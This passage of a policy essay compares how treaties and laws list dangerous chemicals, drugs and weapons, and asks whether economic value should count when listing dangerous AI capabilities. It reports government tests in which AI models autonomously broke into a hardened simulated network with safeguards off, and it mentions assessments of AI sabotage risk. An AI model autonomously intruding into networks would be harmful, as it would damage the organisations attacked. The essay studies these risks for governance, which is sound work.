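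Who controls the assessment matters more when the result is uncertain. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that the model did not cross the threshold then in force for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though its policy required one only for models above the threshold. In May it revised another threshold, for new chemical and biological weapons, to fit the threat more closely. The company's board approves such revisions, so the company can change the thresholds as well as decide which models cross them.

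### Competitors as a reason to proceed

Anthropic's policy also lets the company consider what other developers are doing. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful developers may set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused may lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose five companies' models together create a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If any one company withdrew its model, most people who wanted to misuse it would switch to another, so the chance would fall only to 1.9 percent. Each company can truthfully say its model adds just 0.1 percentage points. If all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 2 percent.

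The policy offers some protection against this. Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies on that comparison to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control.

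Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed for changes, and that the company had specifically warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, since a company can reserve the right to change a promise and still mislead people about how firm it is. Competition from developers without similar commitments is a real problem, but the policy leaves Anthropic to judge how serious it is in each case.

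### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large developers' frameworks from 2025 also separated the finding about capability from the decision to release, while keeping both inside the company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rated dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". An internal safety group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations to the company's leadership, whose decisions a board committee could overrule. Before release, a model with a High capability needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The model's benefits were not part of that standard. However, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

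Under its framework, Google DeepMind tested models against "critical capability levels". If a model reached a level for misuse, a corporate governance body had to approve the case for the model's safety before general release. The framework did not require comparing risks with benefits, but Google DeepMind warned that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

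Meta was more willing to count benefits, and said it considered them along with risks when deciding how to develop and release advanced AI. Senior managers reviewed the risk ratings. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it had described, unless it could reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the capability finding depend partly on what competitors' models can do. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's might not meet the definition, even though it was just as dangerous.

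A finding that a model is dangerous can prevent its developer from launching a product. OpenAI's safety group and Google's governance body may well have resisted the pressure to avoid such findings, but their members worked for companies that wanted to release the models. The Stockholm committee also handles both stages, but it leaves the final decision to governments.

### California and New York

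Company frameworks like these helped shape state laws, as GovAI notes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

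This definition does not include benefits. The billion dollars refers to damage, so a model that earned its users far more would still qualify. Alternatives do matter in a limited way, because the definition excludes risk from information that people could already find in much the same form without an AI model.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled in certain ways. That definition did not mention benefits either, but the bill also forbade large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Judges could have weighed cost when deciding what was "unreasonable", as the court did in the 1991 asbestos case, because the bill did not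 prohibit it. Amendments agreed with the governor later dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

California's law requires a developer to review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but does not set a level of risk at which the developer must withhold it. The developer may therefore let benefits or competitors' conduct influence the decision, as long as it follows its published framework and does not mislead the public about the risk.

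## What the cases show about keeping the stages apart

American AI developers can mostly decide for themselves how to weigh the dangers and benefits of their own models. Older listing systems give less discretion to the people who gain from the decision, though in different ways. The table compares the eight cases on the four questions that distinguish listing procedures, with separate rows for the Rotterdam and Chemical Weapons Conventions.

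| Procedure | Who assesses? | Does the finding bind? | Where do economic value and alternatives enter? | Who decides, and by what majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | One expert committee, for both stages | A negative finding normally ends the proposal | After the risk profile, and through exemptions | All parties, by three fourths if consensus fails |
| Drug treaties | WHO experts | Partly; the effect of negative advice under the 1971 treaty is disputed | Medical value with the experts, other factors with governments | 53 governments, by a simple majority (1961) or two thirds (1971) |
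| REACH restrictions | One committee for risk, another for economics | No | In the second committee's opinion and the final decision | Member states, by a weighted majority, on the Commission's draft |
| American laws that bar cost | The agency that decides | It usually obliges the agency to act | In a later decision, or never for food additives | The agency, subject to the courts |
| IARC and glyphosate | Outside scientists | Not on regulators, but California had to list it | Nowhere | No deciding body |
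| Ozone treaty | Separate panels for science and for technology and economics | No | Alongside the science, in deadlines and exemptions | All parties; two thirds can tighten limits if consensus fails |
| Rotterdam Convention | Government-designated experts | No | Nowhere in the criteria | All parties, by consensus |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A council of 41 governments | No | Production volume helps determine the schedule | Automatic if the council agrees and no state objects, otherwise two thirds |
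| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | European Commission | No separate finding | Benefit is one of eleven criteria for the size of the risk | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

### Questions, people and time

People who want to keep the stages apart may have any of three things in mind:

- Separation of questions means that assessors may not use a product's value as a reason for or against finding it harmful.
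- Separation of people means that those who assess the harm do not also judge the economics or make the decision.
- Separation of time means that the assessors finish before economic arguments begin to count.

A procedure can separate the questions, the timing or the members without separating all three. The Stockholm committee separates the questions and the timing, but the same members do both jobs. The ozone panels have different members but work at the same time. Under the drug treaties, scientists and governments work in sequence, but the scientists also judge medical value and, for coca, whether making cocaine would be profitable. Article 7 of the AI Act separates none of these.

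The eight cases chosen here can show that some claims about separation are too strong, but they cannot establish which arrangement causes better decisions. Several are well documented because something went wrong, and they differ in much besides procedure. Chlorpyrifos comes closest to a controlled comparison, since governments considered it under two treaties in the same fortnight and listed it only under the one with an economic stage. But that treaty also allows votes, exemptions and opt-outs, any of which could explain the result.

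### Protecting the hazard finding

Supporters of separation claim that it protects the hazard finding from economic pressure. The bisphenol A and asbestos cases are both good evidence for this. The finding that bisphenol A posed a risk to cashiers survived an unfavourable economic opinion from another committee. Objections to cost helped overturn the American finding of unreasonable risk from asbestos in 1991, but under the amended law they only won chlorine makers more time. Both the bisphenol A procedure and the amended American law let people make economic arguments separately from the finding.

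Formally separating the questions does little, however, if the person in charge of the assessment wants a particular answer. Mayo (1988) describes how new staff at EPA reassessed the evidence on formaldehyde in 1981 under a newly appointed assistant administrator, John Todhunter. They deleted the highest risk estimates, played down the rat studies that had found cancer, and emphasised the human studies that had not. Preferring human evidence to animal evidence can be reasonable, but it is hard to think of a scientific reason for deleting the highest estimates instead of explaining why they were wrong.

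Assigning the two stages to different people would have made this harder, but governments can undo that separation. In 2025 EPA replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's office. Graham (2026) reports on the change in *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*.

Economic pressure can also influence how a hazard is defined, before any committee reviews a particular chemical. EU laws already provided for action against hormone disruptors when the European Commission set out to define them. The Commission had four options for the criteria and began assessing their economic, social and environmental effects before choosing one. *Scientific Issues Relevant to Setting Regulatory Criteria to Identify Endocrine-Disrupting Substances* objects that this is backwards, since nobody needed an impact study to define X-rays or explosives.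 The objection is sound if the criteria only describe what a hormone disruptor is, but weaker if they also determine how much evidence is enough, because that is partly a policy choice.

The cases suggest that separating hazard assessment from socioeconomic evaluation helps when economic arguments can be raised at a later stage and the assessors do not answer to the people who will decide on listing. Separation does not stop a committee member from asking for more and more data, as the deadlock over brominated dioxins shows.

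### Barring economics from the decision

A stronger claim is that barring economic considerations keeps them from influencing which substances are listed. This is easier to test because researchers have studied a whole list. The EU identifies substances of very high concern by their dangerous properties alone. *Economic interests cloud hazard reductions in the European regulation of substances* (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2022) compares the 303 substances on that list in February 2020 with the 22,425 registered under REACH, and estimates how much each factor changed the odds of listing, holding the others constant.

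The odds of being listed were 184 times as high for a substance with the highest possible score for cancer, mutations and reproductive harm as for one with the lowest. But they were 520 times lower if every country in the European Economic Area made or imported the substance than if none did, and 46 times lower if nobody had published research on it than if it was very well studied. Almost half of the listed substances, 144 of the 303, were neither made nor imported in the area.

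The 520-fold figure probably exaggerates the effect of economics. Companies register a substance because they make or import it, so nearly everything in the comparison group had a producer or importer from the start. The researchers also compared the EU's list with two expert lists of hazardous chemicals that carried no legal consequences. Substances on the EU's list had lower production and import volumes than those on a campaign group's list, but higher volumes than those on the Swedish chemicals agency's list.

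Coria and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why governments proposed the 144 substances without a European market, but stress that their model cannot establish causes. Governments may have chosen chemicals that no other country would defend. Or they may have wanted to stop companies from later adopting these chemicals as substitutes for listed ones, which would be a sensible precaution. Germany and Sweden, which favour strict rules, made many of the proposals.

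Only about 6 percent of proposals failed or were withdrawn. If economics shaped the list, it probably did so mainly when governments chose what to propose. A rule about the grounds for a finding does not cover that choice. It would help to let someone other than a government propose items, as the WHO can under the 1971 drug treaty.

Economic interests have also found other ways around a bar on considering economics. They affected the timing of the American ozone standard in 2011 and helped keep chrysotile asbestos off the Rotterdam list. The bar still has some effect, since EPA has adopted air standards that it knew would be expensive. It controls the reasons officials may give, and sometimes the result, but not which issues they take up or when they decide.

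### The price of a second expert stage

The third claim is that a second expert stage improves decisions enough to justify the delay. Chemical control is slow. According to *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children*, the EU takes about seven years on average to phase out a substance after identifying it as being of very high concern. The average was 6.5 years for substances identified from 2008 to 2010 and 7.7 years for those identified from 2011 to 2013.

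The economic committee caused little of this delay, since it gives its opinion only when a company applies to keep using the substance. American experience also suggests that the first stage is usually the slow one. The National Academies noted that EPA began assessing trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer, in the 1980s and did not expect to finish until 2010. EPA's assessments of formaldehyde and dioxin took similarly long, and no second committee was delaying any of the three. Most of the EU's delay on PFAS also came before the risk committee finished.

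If an economic review delayed a ban on tervane, the imaginary solvent, by six months, the household spray would cause about 40 more cancers than its substitute would have in that time. But without a review, governments might ban every use at once and commit water companies to an extra $3 billion a year. They could avoid most of this dilemma by banning the spray immediately and temporarily exempting water mains while experts studied that use. The EU's economic committee proposed something similar for the PFAS uses it had no time to evaluate.

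The benefits of a second stage are harder to measure, because no government has made the same decision both with and without one. The Rotterdam Convention gives some idea of what is lost without one, since its members have argued for years about whether a listing harms trade and have no expert body to test the claim. A second stage can also fail at its main task, as when the Stockholm committee missed the aircraft industry's use of UV-328. On balance, the cases support having experts on costs and alternatives, but not making them wait for the hazard finding to start work, since the ozone panels worked in parallel without harming the treaty.

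### The argument from inductive risk

Supporters of separation generally accept that assessors make some policy choices, but they think these can be kept apart from judgements about a product's value. One philosophical argument challenges even this. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
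2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner's example is a drug with a toxic ingredient. We would want far more confidence before accepting that the amount is not lethal than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

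The fourth step makes it harder to keep the questions separate. An assessor can err by missing a real danger, which harms people's health, or by raising a false alarm, which deprives them of a useful product. To weigh these errors against each other, the assessor would need to know the product's worth, which separation is supposed to keep out of the assessment.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) extends the argument to earlier stages of research. "Inductive risk", a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas points out that scientists run a similar risk when they choose a statistical test, classify their data and interpret the results.

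Her main example of classification is a study of dioxin that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They had given female rats different doses for two years and examined slides of their livers. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for EPA in 1980, and a panel of seven did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. Douglas gives the number of rats that each evaluation judged to have liver tumours:

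| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The 1990 panel used newer categories for liver abnormalities, but its members still disagreed and decided by majority vote. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while one who counts none may leave the public with too little protection. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

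The usual remedy is to hide from pathologists which dose each animal received. That would not have fully worked here, because rats on the two higher doses had visible liver damage, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

The differing slide counts cast more doubt on precise risk estimates than on findings of hazard. At the middle dose, the 1980 count was three times the 1990 count, which matters a lot to anyone setting a safe limit. But all three evaluations found significantly more tumours at both of the higher doses than in untreated rats. A committee that only had to decide whether dioxin causes cancer in rats would have reached the same answer from any of them. The example does not show that any pathologist was influenced by the consequences of the reading.

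Interpretation can matter even more than classification. With only 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a 1 percent increase in cancer, so the results at the lowest dose fit either a safe threshold or a small continuing risk. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

For Douglas, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. A manufacturer's profits could therefore justify asking for stronger evidence of harm, but could never count as evidence of safety.

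### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's first step. He imagines scientists testing a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientists accept or reject the batch, they will be wrong for one of the two. Jeffrey concludes that they should report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

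Tervane shows that two decisions about the same chemical can require very different standards of evidence. Suppose experts are unsure whether it causes cancer, and a government values preventing one cancer at $50 million. If tervane is harmful, the spray causes 100 cancers a year, a loss of $5 billion. Leaving aside any harm from substitutes, banning the spray costs $50 million, so a ban is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1 percent (50 million divided by 5 billion). The mains would cause the same number of cancers, but replacing the lining costs $3 billion, so the probability would have to exceed 60 percent. At a probability of 30 percent, the government should ban the spray and leave the mains alone, which means that no single answer to whether tervane is a carcinogen serves both decisions.

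This looks like a strong defence of separation, since the scientists could report 30 percent without knowing what the spray or the mains are worth. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 percent, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that this was a serious difficulty. He also conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and does not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without probabilities.

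Douglas's more practical answer is that a probability of cancer would depend on how the pathologists had classified the borderline slides, and a government that received only the final number would never learn about those choices. She adds that people treat scientists as authorities, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of a mistake. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

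MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment. He objects that the argument from inductive risk poorly models assessment by treating it as a series of statistical tests that each end in acceptance or rejection. The criticism is fair where the argument relies on significance levels, but it is less effective against the example of the slides, because a pathologist has to classify a growth before anyone can do statistics on it.

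The argument from inductive risk shows that a hazard assessment cannot be free of values, but it does not show that assessors need to know a product's sales figures. In a two-stage procedure, a mistaken finding of harm leads at first only to a second review, which has much less serious consequences than a ban. Assessors can therefore use the same fairly low standard of evidence for every item, and the later stage can allow a use like the water mains. Value judgements matter much more where a finding leads directly to a ban, as under the Delaney Clause, or where a negative finding closes the case.

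Someone still has to set that standard. This is more pressing when different people handle the two stages, because independent experts who set the standard themselves are not accountable to anyone for the choice. Under the Codex food rules, risk managers set it in advance. According to Millstone (2026), all members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission agreed in 2007 that national authorities would work this way too. Elliott, in *Managing value-laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, similarly wants assessors to make their value judgements openly and in line with social and ethical priorities. A standard set in advance does not depend on who makes a particular product, so it keeps out the economic influence that separation is mainly meant to prevent.

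### Planning around the options

The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008, final version 2009) raises a more practical objection. Its committee considered it a misreading of the 1983 report to think that agencies should shield assessors from the decision their work is meant to inform. Shielded assessors start by asking how large a risk is, and they may spend years refining the estimate without learning anything that would help a government choose between a ban, a filter and a warning label.

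The committee proposed three phases:

1. Officials, assessors and affected groups define the problem and list the options for dealing with it, including doing nothing.
2. Assessors plan and carry out a study of the risk under each option. If the results do not help to distinguish between the options, they return to the planning.
3. Officials combine the results with information on cost and feasibility, and decide.

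The proposal also changes how assessors report uncertainty. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that tervane has no safe dose and its uses cause 200 cancers a year, and a 30 percent chance that the doses people receive are harmless. The average is 140 cancers a year, although the actual number would be either 200 or zero. Under the committee's approach, assessors would instead report a 70 percent chance that banning the spray prevents 100 cancers a year and a 30 percent chance that it prevents none. This is close to what Jeffrey wanted, except that assessors need to know the options first.

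This objection applies to separating the stages in time and, to some extent, to separating the people involved, because it involves bringing assessors and decision makers together at the start. The questions remain separate. The committee kept the 1983 distinction between assessing and managing risk and insisted that managers' preferences must not influence the assessment.

The obvious worry is that managers who meet the assessors early will steer them. The committee replied that a manager can do this without telling them anything about the options, simply by ordering them to make the risk look smaller. It recommended four safeguards:

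- Assessors and managers should have clearly defined roles, and their superiors should judge them on how well they keep to them.
- The agency should publish the assumptions and judgements behind its work.
- It should keep records of the rules, milestones and information used at each important stage.
- Independent reviewers should examine selected decisions every year and publish their findings.

The National Academies' *Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making* proposes a team of senior EPA officials who would tell assessors what problem the agency was trying to solve and which options it was considering. A later National Academies committee agreed that planning an assessment makes it more useful.

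The safeguards are sensible, but most depend on the agency leaders they are meant to restrain. They would have made the formaldehyde changes of 1981 easier to detect but might not have prevented them. Independent review is the strongest of the four because its results are public and come from outside the agency.

The case for early planning is also weaker for a treaty committee than for a domestic agency. A treaty committee usually has only a few options, known from the start, such as elimination, restriction or no listing. Its members can judge whether a chemical harms people far from its source without information on costs. Early planning matters more for exposure and alternatives, because assessors have to know which uses might continue before they can estimate the remaining risk. The Stockholm committee could have used information on which uses of UV-328 might continue well before it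 wrote its recommendation.

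## Whether economic value should count in listing AI capabilities

A capability listing would tie a treaty's obligations to a named ability rather than to a particular model or use. A committee might find, for example, that AI can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Governments would then have to decide whether that ability's value to network defenders should affect the listing, the resulting obligations, or neither. Published proposals for AI treaties offer little guidance on this, partly because the most detailed ones limit the computation used in training rather than what the trained model can do.

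### Draft treaties and red lines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft agreement for the institute. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the draft limits computation:

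- Training runs above 10^24 calculations are illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below 10^22 need neither.
- Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10^23.

The ban starts at a tenth of the number of training calculations at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so the draft would have prohibited its training.

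Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up beneficial capabilities, but it preserves other benefits through general rules. People could keep using existing models, factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, and safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be explicitly exempt.

But no expert body would weigh the benefits of a particular capability. The draft's technical body has seven divisions, covering subjects such as chip tracking and research controls, but none on economic effects. Its director-general can change the limits for 30 days in an emergency. To last longer, the change needs approval from an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. The article on the council does not require either government to explain a veto, so either could protect its AI industry without admitting it.

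Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when such limits should end. Most proposals envisage an end because broad limits sacrifice benefits. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. A council of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen enough, but governments might reject its view because they weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently or are more or less cautious than the council. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy whatever condition the treaty sets, whether or not AI has become safer.

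Calls for "red lines" come closer to capability listing. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, with no exemptions for useful systems. A 2025 statement with tens of thousands of signatures, which Scher and colleagues quote, would prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". The first condition concerns only danger, but the public could give or withhold support for any reason, including economic ones.

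### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations already has an expert body on AI that is separate from the forum where governments discuss it. The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025) instructs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The panel writes one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but must not recommend any. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* says the panel's 40 members present the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. IISD, a sustainable development institute, describes the Dialogue as a place for governments and other interested groups to deliberate.

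The General Assembly created both bodies by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations. But Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the Assembly was appointing the panel's experts, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

Although this arrangement separates the people involved, the same experts cover both opportunities and risks in one report. That would suit a general survey better than a listing decision. A government that opposed a listing could quote the passages on opportunities against those on risks, and the panel could not recommend for or against listing. A treaty could still use the panel's reports as evidence if its own committee made a separate finding of hazard.

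### Autonomous intrusion into hardened networks

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published the best available evidence on one plausible candidate for listing. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, had reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find a way into a network where nobody had planted one.

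Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no account on its Windows systems. It had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department's systems. AISI gave it this objective and no further guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results for three OpenAI models:

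| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. According to AISI, the first model to complete a much easier simulation, in which the network was small and weakly defended, succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts in April.

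Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the conditions of the December test:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict what users can make the models do.
- Automated security software was running, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack.
- Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
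- An error in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud identity services, real users or leftover old systems.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier, but real networks also have careless users and forgotten software that an attacker can exploit. AISI also noted that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes separate tests that included real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

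AISI came close to measuring hazard in the strict sense by testing with the safeguards off. The risk depends on who can obtain the model, how well its safeguards hold and how quickly defenders react. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in future tests. A listing committee could reasonably find that the capability exists, but it would have weaker grounds for predicting how often an attack on a well-staffed company would succeed.

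The committee could use OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability as a starting point for its wording. A model meets this definition if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a goal. The definition does not include usefulness as a criterion. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level.

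### What the capability is worth to defenders

People who repair software need to find flaws as much as attackers do. Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, said in remarks for its annual report that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes his example that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a blog post from the security company Cisco Talos, says that overly restrictive models slow defenders during a live attack.

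Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, thinks that AI currently favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported his view in September, when software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported. The attackers were using cheap models, many of them free to download, against weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

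None of this is direct evidence about autonomous intrusion into hardened networks. The thousand patches show the value of finding flaws, which is only part of breaking into a whole network, and Horne did not say how many depended on AI. The recent attacks hit organisations that had neglected basic precautions. A committee weighing the capability's benefits against its harms today would have no measurements of either.

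### How capabilities differ from chemicals

A government can ban a solvent without affecting the manufacturer's other products. The Astra models are general-purpose, so banning one because it can break into networks would also prevent people from using it to write software and draft letters. Listing the capability instead of the model would let a developer keep selling the model if the developer can reliably block its use for intrusion. But the model would still have the ability, and anyone who stole the model or got around the safeguards could use it.

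The benefits of AI also appear sooner than the harms and are easier to count. A software company knows how many flaws it fixed with AI last month, whereas an attack that disables a country's payment system may never happen. Environmental groups complained of a similar imbalance in the EU's review of PFAS, but the imbalance is probably worse for AI, because scientists can at least measure PFAS in blood.

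Countries do not share the benefits and risks of AI equally. American companies built the strongest models, while many countries without an AI company have hospitals and power grids that an attacker could reach. When the UN appointed its panel, a group of developing countries and China called for the fair inclusion of developing countries, and several delegations emphasised what AI could do for public services, education and health care (Digital Watch). An economic evaluation that added up benefits worldwide would not show who received them. The countries with the most to gain might be able to block a listing, as chrysotile exporters did under the Rotterdam Convention's consensus rule.

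Delaying a listing is more harmful for AI capabilities than for most chemicals. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months, a pace that later models exceeded. At the estimated pace, task length would grow to about 3.5 times its starting value (2^(8.5/4.7)) in the eight and a half months between the EU's two PFAS opinions.

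AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, after which a treaty could do much less to contain the ability. AISI warns that the comparison does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the latest jumps in capability.

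### What an alternative could be

One alternative to a listed capability is a narrower model, such as one that checks source code for flaws but has never learned to move through a network. The nearest evidence comes from biology, where AISI tested open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The method was effective and selective, but the protection might not survive further training by someone who wanted to restore the dangerous ability.

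A developer could also restrict the full model to approved security teams, for testing networks that they own or have permission to attack. Those teams would keep almost all the benefit, but everyone else would depend on their honesty and on the developer's protection against theft. Many of the recent attacks used software originally meant for authorised security testing. Outsiders may also be able to rebuild a restricted tool. AISI has investigated this possibility by asking coding agents to recreate published biological tools from limited information.

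Defenders can also do some of the work with ordinary vulnerability scanners and specialists hired to attack their own networks. Installing security patches promptly would stop many of the attacks that the NCSC has described, since they exploit known weaknesses. It would be less effective against a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a network that followed many recommended practices.

Under the ozone treaty's essential-use test, network defence would easily count as critical to society, so the decision would depend on how good the alternatives are. Experts would have to test each alternative for danger as well as adequacy, because a narrower model that finds flaws for defenders would also help attackers. They would have to repeat the tests often, since an inadequate substitute may become adequate within six months.

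### Four designs for a listing procedure

| Design | Where benefits count | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits excluded throughout | Nowhere | The Delaney Clause on food additives |
| Benefits among the listing criteria | In the decision to list, together with danger | Article 7 of the EU AI Act |
| Benefits in a second expert stage | In the decision to list, after a finding of hazard | The Stockholm Convention |
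| Listing on hazard alone | In the obligations and exemptions | The American toxics law since 2016 |

These designs, and most of the arguments for and against them, come from the treaties and laws on chemicals, drugs and weapons. Writers on AI treaties do not compare listing procedures, but they contribute some of the arguments: that limits sacrifice benefits, that nobody can predict which training run will be dangerous, and that companies will try to influence any test they must pass to reach a market.

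The network example depends on the assumption that a listing forbids companies from offering the public any model that has the capability, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

### Excluding benefits throughout

Some harms may be so large that no ordinary benefit could justify risking them. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that governments demand strict precautions against far smaller dangers, such as those of nuclear power. If benefits don't count, companies gain nothing by exaggerating them, and the committee can act as soon as it has enough evidence of danger. The case for excluding benefits is strongest for a capability with almost no lawful use, much like the nerve agent sarin under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

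Network intrusion has lawful uses. Under this design, the committee would list it on AISI's evidence, and OpenAI would have to withdraw both Astra models from the public or prove that it had removed the ability. Defenders in countries that obeyed the treaty would lose the models too, while criminals could wait for a downloadable model from a country that had not joined.

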